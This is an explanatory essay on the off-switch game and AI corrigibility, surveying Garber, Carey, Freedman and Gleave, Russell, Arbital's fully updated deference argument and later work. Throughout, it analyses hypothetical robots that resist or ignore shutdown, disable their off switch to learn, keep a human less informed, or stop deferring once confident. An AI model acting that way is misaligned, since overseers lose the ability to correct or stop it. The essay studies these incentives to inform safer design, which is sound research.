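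In Garber and colleagues' *partially observable* off-switch game, chance first picks the state of the world. The human and the robot each observe something that may depend on it. The robot then acts, switches itself off or defers, and if it defers, the human allows the plan or stops it. The two share a payoff that depends on the state and on whether the plan went ahead. The human may not know the plan's utility, so she can't always allow it exactly when that utility is zero or more. She is rational in that she does as well as she can with what she knows, including anything she can infer from the robot's choice to defer. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of strategies that gives the highest average payoff.

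Their main example is about deleting files. Harriet's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Robbie has some code that will do the job, and only he knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero. Running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
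|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose Robbie always asks. If Harriet has version 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so she says no. If she has 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she says yes. The code then runs only on version 2.0, and the average payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if Robbie runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Harriet still says no on 1.0 and yes on 2.0. The code now runs in every case except the one that would crash her computer, and the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal pair of strategies. So when Robbie has legacy code, he doesn't consult Harriet, even though she is perfectly rational, they share the same payoff, and in one of the four cases she would have been right to stop him.

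His reason is that asking would do more harm than good. A Harriet with version 1.0 would refuse code that would have worked, for fear that it was modern code that would crash her machine. In the 2017 game Robbie never has this problem, because Harriet knows everything relevant that he knows. Garber and colleagues prove that if the robot's observations add nothing to the human's, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot always defers, even if the human doesn't know the full state of the world. They also prove that if the human's observations add nothing to the robot's, there is an optimal pair in which the robot never defers.

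In the cases in between, the robot doesn't always defer more as the human learns more. One variant of the example has three versions of the operating system and two types of code. When Harriet can see only the first digit of her version number, Robbie always asks and the average payoff is 1. When she can see the whole number, he runs one type of code without asking and the average payoff rises to 4/3. Her extra knowledge makes possible a plan in which the code runs in every case except the single disastrous one, but the plan works only if Robbie doesn't always ask.

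Giving the robot less information can also make it defer to the human less. In the full version of the paper, Garber and colleagues describe a bug-fixing assistant that is more useful to novice programmers than to experts. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it acts alone only when there are many. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases.

### What the robot can tell her

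The obvious remedy is for them to share what they know. If Robbie could tell Harriet which type of code he had, she would allow it exactly when it suited her computer. The average payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the highest possible, and he could always defer. More generally, if the robot can send enough different messages to describe anything it might observe, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which it always defers. But if the *human* can tell the robot everything she observes, there is one in which it never defers, because it can make the decision just as well without her.

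A robot that can send the human a few messages may defer less than one that can send none. Garber and colleagues describe a game in which the robot may observe any of three situations. If it can send no messages, it always defers, and the average payoff is 7.5. With two messages, it can tell the human which of the first two situations it is in and act alone in the third, which raises the average to 9.75. With three messages, it can describe every situation, and it always defers again. Under the published payoffs, a robot with two messages could also average 9.75 by always deferring and using one message for two of the situations. Raising one of the payoffs by half breaks this tie and leaves their conclusion intact.

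In the middle case, the robot's decision to ask gives the human information. The same happens in the files example, where Harriet can tell from being asked that the code is modern if she knows Robbie's strategy. Real people may not reason this way, so Garber and colleagues also consider a human who judges the plan only by what she has observed herself. The odd results about knowing more and deferring less still hold, and giving this human more information can now also reduce the payoff. In one of their examples, it falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when she can distinguish three situations instead of only ruling out the worst. A robot could therefore have an incentive to keep her less informed, even though it wants only what is best for her.

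Garber and colleagues use these games to show what can happen, but they leave open how often anything similar would happen outside their examples. They still assume that asking carries no penalty, that the game has one round and that the human is rational. They also study the best possible pairs of strategies, which they prove can be hard to compute, so a real robot might not find them.

Even if Harriet is better off on average when Robbie skips a question, Garber and colleagues argue that her payoff may not include everything she cares about. For instance, she might want the final say over what runs on her computer. In the file example, this would lower her average payoff by 0.75 if Robbie couldn't tell her what he knew. If he could, she would have both the final say and the best payoff. Telling her takes two messages when there are two types of code. A machine that proposes to reorganise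 an energy supply would have to explain far more, and the person listening would have time to hear only part of it.

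## If the robot's prior is wrong or leaves out the truth

A robot can be wrong about what Harriet wants in two ways, which people often confuse. Its prior may give her true preferences too little weight, or its hypothesis space may leave them out, which gives them zero probability. Evidence can correct the first error but not the second, because updating multiplies each probability by some number, so a probability of zero stays zero.

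In the airline seat example, Robbie multiplies the odds that Harriet prefers the window by four each time she accepts a window seat without looking at the seat map. If he starts by giving that preference a probability of one in a thousand, five such flights raise it to about one half, but if he starts at zero, it stays at zero no matter how many flights she takes.

### When a wrong prior does no harm

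The off-switch game has only one round, so Robbie has no chance to correct his beliefs. But he doesn't need to if he is sure that Harriet chooses rightly and thinks his plan could be either good or bad for her, because he then lets her decide whether it goes ahead.

Suppose a hotel is actually worth −5 to Harriet, and she never makes mistakes. One version of Robbie treats every value between −10 and +90 as equally likely. That range includes the true value, but it makes his estimate far too high. Another version considers only values between +10 and +90 possible.

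| Robbie's prior | Sure that Harriet chooses rightly | Thinks she errs 5 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gives harm too little weight (−10 to +90) | Δ = 0.5: he asks, and she stops him | Δ = −1.55: he books |
| Rules harm out (+10 to +90) | Δ = 0: he has no reason to ask | Δ = −2.5: he books |

Only the Robbie in the top left has a positive incentive to wait. In the top right, he thinks Harriet is fallible, and his confidence outweighs her judgement under the error-rate rule from the previous section. In the bottom row, he sees nothing for Harriet to prevent.

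The Robbie in the top left would also ask if the hotel were worth −40, even though he had ruled out that value. He needs only some hypothesis in which the plan is bad for her, even if that hypothesis is wrong. So in the one-round game, leaving the truth out of a robot's hypothesis space removes its incentive to ask only if the robot is then sure that its plan is harmless, or is nearly sure and doubts the human's judgment.

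### Carey's faulty robot

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot that ignores shutdown commands because of a programming error. At each step a human recommends an action, and the robot sees the recommendation but does whatever it thinks is best for her. She is equally likely to be either of two types. A risky plan is worth 2 to the first type and −50 to the second, while a safe plan is worth 1 to both.

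In nine cases out of ten, the robot has the right formula for these values. In the tenth, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot calculates that the risky plan is worth 2 to the first type and 54 to the second. It doesn't allow for the possibility that its formula is wrong, and it assumes that the human recommends the best action at least 99 per cent of the time.

The faulty robot prefers the risky plan whichever type it believes the human to be, so no recommendation from her can change its choice. One time in twenty, the robot is faulty and the human is the second type, and she loses 50. This lowers her average result by 2.5, which is more than she can gain in all the other cases combined. Carey then adds a shutdown command in several ways and checks each time whether the human has any strategy that leaves her ahead on average.

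| Game | What the faulty robot does | Can she come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| No shutdown command | Takes the risky plan, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1 | No |
| The robot may ignore the command | Ignores it, since it values being off at only 0 | No |
| Designers hard-code obedience to the command | Starts the risky plan, expecting her not to stop it, and shuts down when she does | Yes, by 0.9 with a cautious strategy |
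| Hard-coded, but the robot can avoid the point where she gives the command | Avoids it, since she might give the command by mistake | No |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a robot with the right formula | No, she gets 0 |
| The same, but shutting down earns as much as carrying on, and avoiding the command costs a little | Lets her give the command and obeys | Yes |
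| The same, but avoiding the command gains a little | Avoids it | No |

The last two games use a simple version of the indifference proposal. The result depends on a trivial gain, which a robot might get by taking the shutdown button apart and using the parts for something else.

The modelling error throughout is that the robot leaves out the true value of the risky plan, not that its prior is wrong. It correctly believes that the two types are equally likely, but it thinks the plan is worth either 2 or 54 when the true value is −50, so it rules out harm. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conflates the two failures when it summarises Carey's result as being about "a wrong prior over the human's rationality or values".

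Carey encourages this reading by saying that a trivial change to his games would produce the same problems from an erroneous prior. He is right if the prior is extreme enough, but repeating the order has very different effects on the two errors. Suppose the robot has the right formula and thinks the second type is 100 times as likely as the first to order a shutdown. After one order, it will carry on only if it originally gave the second type a probability below about 1 in 2,500. If she repeats the order and the robot counts it as fresh evidence, the threshold drops to about 1 in 250,000. With the sign error, the robot treats an order to shut down as a mistake whichever type she is, so it will carry on however often she repeats the order.

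He also says that a robot with either error won't converge on the truth. That is correct for the sign error and for a prior that gives the truth no probability. But a robot whose prior gives the truth too little probability will generally still converge on it, provided the robot gets enough evidence and interprets it correctly.

Carey's main point doesn't depend on this distinction. People want a shutdown button for when everything else has gone wrong, so it should work even if the designers made a serious mistake in the prior, the reward function or the list of actions. He would prefer a small module, simple enough to verify, that watches for shutdown commands and overrides the rest of the system. Even if much of its other code were wrong, the robot would need a slight incentive to keep the module and no incentive to damage it. Carey thinks an assistance game could include such a system,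 but his last four games show how hard it is to get those incentives right.

### More rounds and longer plans

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* changes the game but not the robot's prior. Freedman and Gleave let the robot propose whole plans that depend on the human's replies, such as asking about one action, taking it if she agrees and then asking about another. They also let the robot sit out a round. They make explicit that the human can tell the robot to shut down but can't force it to, so the robot chooses whether to comply.

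In the first example, the game has 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes one, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that this action is bad for her, but the other may be good and 99 rounds remain. So it stays on, does nothing this round, and proposes the other action in the next.

That may well serve her if she objected only to the first action. But she may have wanted the robot off because it was misreading her in general, a reason its model of her doesn't include. Freedman and Gleave fix the example by letting her say "wait" as well as "off", which gives the robot a better account of what her words mean. If she says "off" when she could have said "wait", the robot no longer has a reason to stay on.

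The other two examples call for opposite fixes. Long plans are hard to judge, so a human who wrongly stops a good plan one time in ten might make more mistakes as the plans get longer, which would give the robot more reason to overrule her. The robot could avoid this by asking about one small step at a time, but then it would ask before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate, and nobody would want it in the house. The best robot would sometimes act without asking but would still shut down when told to.

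Freedman and Gleave find these robots' failures somewhat reassuring, because the robots tend to pause or wait for more information and are unlikely to do what the human rejected. I would not extend that reassurance to Carey's robot, which fails by carrying out the plan the human is trying to stop. Unlike Carey's robot, the robots in the post have a roughly accurate picture of the human.

A commenter under the post similarly argued that human error is mostly manageable if the robot knows exactly how a person errs and its prior covers their values, but that serious problems begin when its model is wrong. An assistance game lets people correct a robot's beliefs about its objective, but doesn't give them the same control over how it forms those beliefs. Someone who replied agreed that this was a severe problem, doubted that anyone could eliminate it, and favoured robots that maintain several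 models of human behaviour or learn by some method other than Bayesian updating.

### The paperclip worth 12 cents

In *Human Compatible*, Russell shows how a robot that considers too narrow a range of hypotheses can learn the wrong thing from good evidence. In his example, a paperclip and a staple are together worth one dollar to Harriet, and the robot, Robbie, has to learn how much each is worth. Robbie is certain that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents, but its true value is 12 cents, which makes a staple worth 88.

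Robbie offers her four paperclips for one staple. She refuses because the staple is worth 88 cents to her and the four paperclips are worth only 48. This looks irrational to Robbie. Even if a paperclip is worth only 25 cents, she has turned down a dollar's worth of paperclips to keep a staple worth 75 cents, and the mistake would be bigger if paperclips were worth more.

Russell explains in an endnote that Robbie expects large mistakes to be rarer than small ones, as with a noisily rational human. With β set at 25 cents for illustration, the earlier formula gives these figures:

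| Value of a paperclip | What the trade is worth to Harriet | Chance that she refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cents | −40 cents | 83% |
| 25 cents | +25 cents | 27% |
| 30 cents | +50 cents | 12% |
| 50 cents | +150 cents | 0.2% |

Robbie never considers the value in the first row. Of the values he does consider, 25 cents makes her refusal least surprising, so he shifts his belief towards it. Ten refusals multiply the odds of 25 cents over 30 cents by about 3,400. If he keeps making the offer, he eventually becomes certain that the value is 25 cents.

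Robbie would have recovered from a prior that merely gave the truth too low a probability. If he had been choosing between 12 and 25 cents and had given 12 only one chance in a thousand, the same ten refusals would have made him about 99 per cent sure of 12.

The ten refusals in a row were a clue that something was wrong, because someone who valued paperclips at 25 cents would do that only about twice in a million tries. But updating only compares the hypotheses on the list with one another, and doesn't check whether the best one fits the evidence well. Robbie is now ready to make the trade for Harriet, which would lose her 40 cents each time, and he counts every objection as another slip.

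Russell says that this error is hardly dire when the choice is between paperclips and staples. It would be dire if Robbie were weighing length of life against quality of life for a seriously ill Harriet, or population size against resource use for everyone.

### The orange sky

Robbie could avoid this particular mistake with a prior that covers a wider range of exchange rates. Russell suggests including negative values, in case Harriet would pay someone to take her staples away. A bell-shaped prior over every possible exchange rate would be wide enough.

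But Harriet might value paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends. Robbie's prior covers only single numbers, so widening its range wouldn't capture this preference. The prior would have to include the possibility that the value depends on the day of the week.

In Russell's best-known example, Harriet cares about the climate, and Robbie starts with a long list of things she may care about, including sea level, temperature, rainfall, hurricanes and deforestation. He learns how much weight she gives to each by watching her, but the list leaves out the colour of the sky, which she also cares about. If Robbie can do slightly better on the listed items by turning the sky orange, Russell writes, "he will not hesitate to do it".

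The robot might still hesitate, depending on his doubts about the items that *are* on the list. If he thinks the plan might reduce rainfall that Harriet needs, and he trusts her judgement, the theorem still gives him a reason to put it to her. But he has no concept of sky colour, so he would describe the plan only in terms of rainfall and temperature. Because his description would have the same gap as his hypothesis space, she might approve the plan without finding out what it would do to the sky.

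Neth uses Russell's orange sky example to illustrate a different failure, in which a confident robot goes ahead without asking because it doubts the answer it would get. A more cautious prior might be enough to stop that robot, but it wouldn't make Russell's robot aware that the colour of the sky matters.

### Looking for what is missing

Russell's remedy of ruling nothing out would need a prior that allows for an unlimited number of attributes Robbie hasn't thought of. When Robbie couldn't explain Harriet's decisions by the attributes he knew, he would infer that another attribute affected them and try to find out what it was. Russell knew of no such robot in 2019, though he thought the idea fitted within then-current thinking about machine learning.

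A robot that allows for human error can explain almost any single decision. If a paperclip is worth 25 cents, Harriet will still refuse the trade about one time in four, so one refusal gives the robot no reason to look for a new hypothesis. Ten refusals in a row would, but someone trying to switch off a dangerous machine may not get ten attempts.

Milli and colleagues propose a trial period that collects such evidence early, while the robot still obeys every order. But their test catches only errors that make the robot's predictions wrong. Carey imagines a robot whose software records two different actions as one, and which always performs the worse of the two. The human keeps choosing the better action, and the robot records every prediction as correct. It passes the test and performs the worse action from then on. If the better action was to shut down, the robot will permanently ignore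 instructions to do so.

More recent work makes the hypothesis space more flexible. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the robot learn the human's utility from her choices with a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole curves. In their example, the robot learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto from comparisons between recipes, without anyone specifying the curve's shape in advance. They also recover the earlier results about uncertainty and deference. However, they assume that the human's tastes are drawn from the robot's prior and that both players know this, so the prior can't be wrong. The robot also can't learn a preference about salt, because the example keeps every ingredient except butter fixed.

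*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, 2025) comes closer to what Russell had in mind. It extends assistance games so that the human's goals are a changing set of sentences, with no list fixed beforehand. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for twelve and later add "no dairy". The agent uses a language model to propose goals during the conversation, drop those that no longer fit and rank the rest by comparing them in pairs. It then acts on the most likely goal and can ask more about the others.

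One of their tests separates the two failures. They gave the ranking method 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was certain to be among the 20 candidates, the method ranked it first every time, while a language model simply asked to choose was right in about 55 to 65 per cent of cases. When the system had to generate its own candidates, which might not include the right answer, the ranking method succeeded in only a third of cases and did no better than the alternatives. The test used quiz questions rather than anyone's preferences, but the result suggests that weighing hypotheses is now much easier than coming up with the right one.

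In simulated grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, at least one version of the agent matched or beat agents that didn't track goals explicitly. Ma and colleagues don't claim that it reaches the best decision or settles on the right goals, and they didn't test whether it accepts shutdown. The agent is a working system similar to Russell's robot, but it can still miss a goal that nobody mentions and the language model doesn't generate.

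### Why designers can't just add doubt

Designers might guard against overconfidence by making the robot very unsure of everything. The extra doubt can make up for a prior that underrates harm, but it makes the robot less useful. It also doesn't help if the prior leaves out the true value. A Robbie that starts out thinking every value from 25 to 75 cents is equally likely still ends up certain of 25 if the true value is lower.

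Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured this in a part of the 2017 paper that popular accounts leave out. They imagine a designer who builds robots for customers she hasn't met. She knows from market research how the customers' preferences vary, and each robot will get a rough indication of what its own customer wants. She can make the robots more uncertain by programming them to treat this indication as less reliable than it is. In the simulations, this strengthened the robots' incentive to defer, but the customers did best when the robot's uncertainty matched the true posterior, meaning the correct probabilities after updating on the indication.

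When there is one plan and Harriet errs occasionally, too much doubt can do fairly little harm. The overconfident Robbie of the previous section left Harriet 6.7 worse off on average by not asking. If he makes the opposite mistake, believing the range is −40 to +60 when it is really −10 to +90, he asks when he should have booked. With her error rate still at 5 per cent, this leaves her only about 1.6 worse off on average. This gives some support to the advice of Milli and colleagues to err on the side of obedience.

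Making Robbie disregard evidence loses Harriet more value when he also has to decide what to propose. Suppose there are ten hotels, one worth 60 to Harriet and nine worth −20, and he has good evidence about which is the right one. If he uses the evidence, he proposes that hotel and she gets 60. If his designer has told him to disregard it, he picks a hotel at random, Harriet rejects it nine times out of ten, and she gets 6 on average. He is then willing to be switched off but nearly useless to her. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, demanding a stronger incentive to defer also reduced the robot's value more sharply when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that human oversight will probably be harder to secure as an AI's decisions become more complex.

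## Whether the incentive lasts once the robot has learned

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn at the end of their 2017 paper that if a robot has sources of information other than the human's decision, it may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. They left games with a series of decisions for later work. In 2025, Benavoli and colleagues still listed a repeated version of their own off-switch model as future work.

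### Disabling the switch to learn

Russell's hotel example, with some additions that are not in the paper or the book, shows when this would be worthwhile. Robbie again thinks the hotel is worth between −40 and +60 to Harriet. He can ask her, or he can disable the switch, read her old travel records and book only if they suggest she would like it. Her answer and the records may each mislead him, with a probability that doesn't depend on what the hotel is worth to her.

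| How often each source is wrong | Ask Harriet | Disable the switch, read the records, decide |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is ever wrong | 18 | 18 |
| Harriet never, the records 2% | 18 | 17.5 |
| Harriet 5%, the records 2% | 16.7 | 17.5 |

The last row is the only one where Robbie does better by disabling the switch. Reading the records and still letting Harriet decide would be worth 16.75, because she would sometimes stop him from booking a hotel she would have liked.

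In a single round, if Harriet never errs, evidence from other sources can reduce Robbie's incentive to defer to her to zero but can't make it negative. Whatever he has read, his updated beliefs are just another prior, and the theorem holds for every prior. Robbie can have a positive reason to bypass Harriet only if she can err, asking her has a downside, or he loses something by being switched off.

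His incentive to defer can also shrink while the switch stays in place. Suppose the records narrow his range for the hotel's value to Harriet from between −40 and +60 to between −10 and +40, and later to between +2.5 and +27.5. His incentive falls from 8 to 1 and then to zero. If each question takes time worth 2 to Harriet, he stops asking at the second stage, even though he still thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she would dislike the hotel.

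In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot also obeyed less and less as it learned. A robot that has learned disobeys only the orders it takes to be mistakes, but it may misjudge which orders are mistaken.

### The argument from fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection to getting corrigibility from uncertainty. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, and this one puts the case of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organisation of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of "Corrigibility". The argument has six steps:

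1. An AI is unsure which of several utility functions is the right one, and it believes that people act on the right one.
2. If people try to switch it off, it therefore has a reason to let them, because they know something about its goal that it doesn't.
3. But if people's behaviour reflects the right goal, the AI can learn the goal by observing them.
4. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.
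5. It can foresee this, so it already has a reason to avoid being switched off before it has finished learning.
6. If its rule for learning from people was wrong, it ends up with the wrong goal and resists anyone who tries to correct it.

In Arbital's example, the AI considers three utility functions and is pursuing the first when its programmers approach the shutdown button. It concludes that the first must be wrong and gives each of the others a probability of one half. Arbital uses only symbols, so the numbers here are invented. The AI would score 100 by pursuing the right utility function and 0 by pursuing the wrong one, and people would score 60 on their own.

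| What the AI does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Carries on with the first goal | 0 |
| Picks one of the other two | 50 |
| Pursues a mixture of the two | 50 |
| Shuts down and leaves the matter to people | 60 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns which goal is right, then pursues it | 95, if learning uses up 5 |

Without the last row, the AI would shut down. This only requires people to do better than the AI's best compromise between the goals it still considers possible. Any compromise gets worse as the number of possible goals grows and as they conflict more. If there are only two and they are easy to combine, such as making paperclips and making staples, the AI might do better by making half of each than by deferring.

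The last row changes the answer because the AI can gain the knowledge that made people worth deferring to while keeping its competence. It doesn't yet know which goal it will end up with, but it knows it will want to be running either way. The robot in Freedman and Gleave's hundred-round game stayed on for much the same reason.

Designers might try to block step 3 by making an AI that believes it can't learn the right goal from human behaviour. According to Arbital, this would undo step 2. If the AI can't learn anything about its goal from what people do, it has no reason to expect them to do a good job of pursuing that goal once it shuts down. Russell also accepts that doubts average out if nothing can resolve them.

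Step 6 makes the argument worrying, and it can happen to Robbie. Suppose Harriet's records are full of expensive hotels because her employer paid for them, and Robbie's program assumes that she paid. A hotel she must pay for herself is worth −20 to her. His prior of −40 to +60 includes that value, but every record he reads makes him more confident that she would like the hotel. Harriet then tries to change his program so that it checks who paid. Judged by his current rule, the change would make him turn down hotels that are good for her, so he has a reason to prevent it.

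It would help if the AI took an attempt to shut it down as evidence that its conclusions would be worse than people's even after it had considered all the evidence. But the attempt is itself evidence, so the AI would update on it and then trust its new conclusions just as it trusted its earlier ones. Arbital compares the belief the AI would need with a puzzle called Death in Damascus. You must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people extremely well, has told you that whichever you choose will be the wrong choice. Decision theorists have ways to represent such a situation, but Arbital leaves open whether any of these methods could be used to build a corrigible machine.

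### "Yes and yes"

Russell accepts step 4 but disagrees with MIRI about how much it matters. On page 200 of *Human Compatible*, he gives "two possible answers" to whether Robbie will eventually stop deferring to Harriet: "yes and yes".

In the benign case, where the prior includes Harriet's true preferences, Robbie will eventually do exactly what she would do in his place, and Russell writes that she will never want to switch him off. The other "yes" covers a prior that rules out her true preferences, as in the paperclip example.

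Russell's condition for the benign case is too weak. The Robbie who misreads the travel records became certain of something false even though his prior included the truth. To avoid this, he also needed a correct account of how Harriet's behaviour depends on what she wants, and evidence that could distinguish the possibilities. Even if Robbie knew her preferences perfectly, Harriet might still want to stop him, for example if he were booking a hotel that she knew had closed last week and he didn't.

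Alex Turner, who had worked at Russell's research centre for two summers, raised a related objection in a 2019 review, *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*. He thought Russell had partly answered the problem of fully updated deference by insisting on a prior that rules nothing out. But he didn't see what would stop an AI from learning how a person behaves, updating on that, and then no longer letting her correct it. He allowed that this might be fine if designers were very confident that they could extract true preferences from behaviour. He also worried more broadly that the approach depends on each of a series of components being right enough. He preferred designs such as an agent that takes whichever action it predicts a person would rate most highly after long thought, because he expected errors in such predictions to do less damage. A commenter replied that designers would also have to specify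 what counts as long thought, so this wasn't obviously much more robust.

### Russell and Yudkowsky

The two sides argued directly in October 2022, after Scott Alexander wrote about the Arbital article in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. Alexander imagines an AI that has learned to care about people's favourite colour but otherwise badly misunderstands them. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips in that colour, and its best guess is blue. People try to shut it down, pointing out that they know their favourite colour and it doesn't. It asks them, they tell it red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

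Russell objected that an AI could be certain of something so bad only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. In his view, the example only restates that an AI with a fixed objective has an incentive to avoid being switched off. He also considered a prior that rules out the truth but includes something very close to it. If maximising the slightly wrong utility function still gave people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they would probably be far better off than without the AI.

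Alexander wrote that the same considerations apply if the AI's final utility function differs from people's by only 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. That is right about the AI's incentive to resist but not about the harm. On the scale used above, people who switched off Russell's nearly correct machine would get 60 instead of 99.9. But Russell measures the error by how much people lose, and a small error in a utility function can cause a very large loss, as with the robot that would turn the sky orange.

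Yudkowsky replied that the AI stops listening once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain, and that it will protect itself earlier if it can see that point coming. He thinks that, for any learning rule anybody knows how to state, the AI's average over the remaining possibilities will then be so far from human values that maximising it destroys everything people care about. The first claim follows from the mathematics of the game, in which Robbie stops asking while he still has doubts. The second is a prediction that Yudkowsky didn't prove in the exchange.

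Russell's other main reply was that "do nothing, keep observing" is itself an action, and the off-switch argument applies to it. If the AI might be blocking a railway line or using up scarce resources while it observes, it can't be sure that people would allow this, so it should let them decide. He asked what the issue would be if observing were guaranteed to be harmless.

He is right if people are rational in the theorem's sense. Suppose Robbie proposes to stay on, learn everything about Harriet and then act, and she understands this plan and refuses. A rational Harriet refuses only plans that are worse for her than having him off, so Robbie should accept her refusal. The AI in the Arbital example infers from the button only that its first goal was wrong. It thinks people are making a mistake if they shut it down for good, because it expects to score 95 where they would score 60. So the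 argument from fully updated deference also assumes that people are fallible or can't foresee what the machine would do with more time. Either assumption is plausible if the machine is far more capable than they are.

Russell also defended learning values from people against the charge that it merely moves the problem up a level. He said that someone who can't find the square root of a trillion-digit number in his head has made progress if he writes down an algorithm for square roots and proves it correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves, but he thought neither a perfect rule nor an imperfect one would produce a machine that accepts correction. People would never need to stop a machine with a perfect rule, and a machine with an imperfect rule wouldn't let them fix it.

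Alexander declined to take a side. He thought the crux was whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

### Does a machine that learns correctly need an off switch?

In a discussion of *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a commenter agreed that uncertainty makes a difference only while there is something left to learn, but didn't find fully updated deference a very compelling objection. Ivan Vendrov has argued in more detail that the objection is weak, although he says that almost none of the alignment researchers he knows consider utility uncertainty promising, and that they most often give fully updated deference as the reason.

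Vendrov first sets aside the problem of a bad prior. In the Arbital example, the AI gives the true human utility function a probability of zero, which any supporter of Russell's approach would agree is fatal. If the true function is instead one of the three candidates, Vendrov argues, people can't complain about the AI staying on when it is right that shutting down would be bad by their own standards. Otherwise the AI has made a mistake, and he expects more capable machines to make fewer mistakes.

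Greater capability would correct only some of Robbie's mistakes. A more capable Robbie would notice sooner that a hotel had closed, but he might still assume that Harriet paid for her own rooms if that assumption is part of the rule he uses to decide what counts as evidence of her wishes. By that rule, the assumption isn't a mistake. Someone made this objection to Vendrov, adding that people who knew how to encode values that would eventually be correct wouldn't need a machine they can shut down.

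Vendrov thinks the problem is better understood as a bad prior combined with competitive pressure, since developers may select systems more for effective action than for accurate beliefs. He does not claim that utility uncertainty will work, and he recognises that it leaves much of the difficulty of alignment in the prior and the model of human behaviour.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that uncertainty doesn't by itself make a machine corrigible after it has updated on all the evidence. Its designers still need a procedure for learning values that would give the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers think such a procedure is very hard to find, and they became interested in corrigibility because it might make one unnecessary. Christiano considers fully updated deference a good argument that uncertainty can't remove the need for one.

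Christiano also explained how someone could accept all this and remain optimistic. As he understood Russell in conversation, Russell thinks the problem may be hard in the limit, but that limit may be far away, and cognitive science might keep up with AI so that people always have a good enough account of human values for the machines that exist at the time. Christiano found this mostly plausible if the approach only has to work for a short time, or if AI does much of the cognitive science. He also thought that realistic uncertainty about what people want was very unlikely to lead an AI to murder everyone, because people obviously don't want that. Alexander's paperclip story therefore exaggerates one kind of error, though a machine could avoid that error and still be badly wrong about less obvious human preferences.

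Vendrov and Christiano reach different conclusions, but both accept that a machine with a sound prior and a sound model of people would eventually stop deferring, and that this could be acceptable. They disagree about what the off switch is for. If it is a way for Harriet to tell Robbie what she wants, he can do without it once he knows. If it is a safeguard against errors in Robbie's model of Harriet, he can't be left to decide when she no longer needs it, because he would use the same model to decide. Most people who worry about shutdown want the safeguard, and on that point the critics have the stronger argument. Carey wanted a separate module for shutdown for the same reason.

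Other defenders reply that nobody should want a machine to keep deferring regardless of the evidence. In their view, a good Bayesian that saw people frantically trying to stop it would eventually conclude that its list of hypotheses was missing something. About thirty bits of evidence, or odds of a billion to one, should be enough. That seems a reasonable requirement for a well-built machine, but the robot would meet it only if it found the attempts surprising, and a robot that expects people to panic about good plans would not.

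### Work from 2025 and 2026

A robot can become impossible to correct well before it has finished learning. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with an example in which a person and a robot take turns stacking blocks into one of two shapes. At one point, someone building shape A must place the next block at the side, while someone building shape B could place it at the side or on top. The person wants shape A, and the robot assigns this a probability of *b*.

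A standard learning robot assumes that she acts as though she were building alone and is equally likely to make either of the moves that suit shape B. If she places a block at the side, the probability of A rises from *b* to 2*b*/(1 + *b*), even if she never makes a mistake. For a robot that starts at 30 per cent, this is only 46 per cent, so it goes on to complete shape B. Placing a block on top would only make it more confident in B. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, nothing she can do will stop it from building the wrong shape, even though it considered the right one possible from the start.

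To fix this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes she chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she had wanted shape B, placing the block on top would have been a better choice, because only someone building B would do that. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean shape A, whatever it believed before. The two robots can start with the same uncertainty, but only this one is correctable, because it interprets her actions differently. The guarantee covers only tasks in which a single move can identify the goal, and a person who wanted a third shape would have no move that showed the robot this.

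Other recent work differs on whether deference should come from uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that an AI must represent uncertainty to defer to people, assuming it reasons as a Bayesian and maximises expected utility. Even then, the AI may lose that uncertainty as it learns. *The Veto Variable* points to a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an agent that has no preference between longer and shorter runs before shutdown. This would not require the agent to doubt its objective.

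*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate goal and ranks it above the machine's ordinary task, so no gain on the task can outweigh it. Learning more about what Harriet wants would then give Robbie no reason to stop obeying her. The paper also contains a proof that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so a machine can have either without the other. Russell's benign "yes" describes a machine that does good without accepting correction, while his critics want one that still accepts correction if it fails to do good. Russell's warning about loopholes also applies to a separate goal of deference, because that goal has to be specified correctly too.

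## Whether the robot would reason as the theorem requires, and whether it can be built

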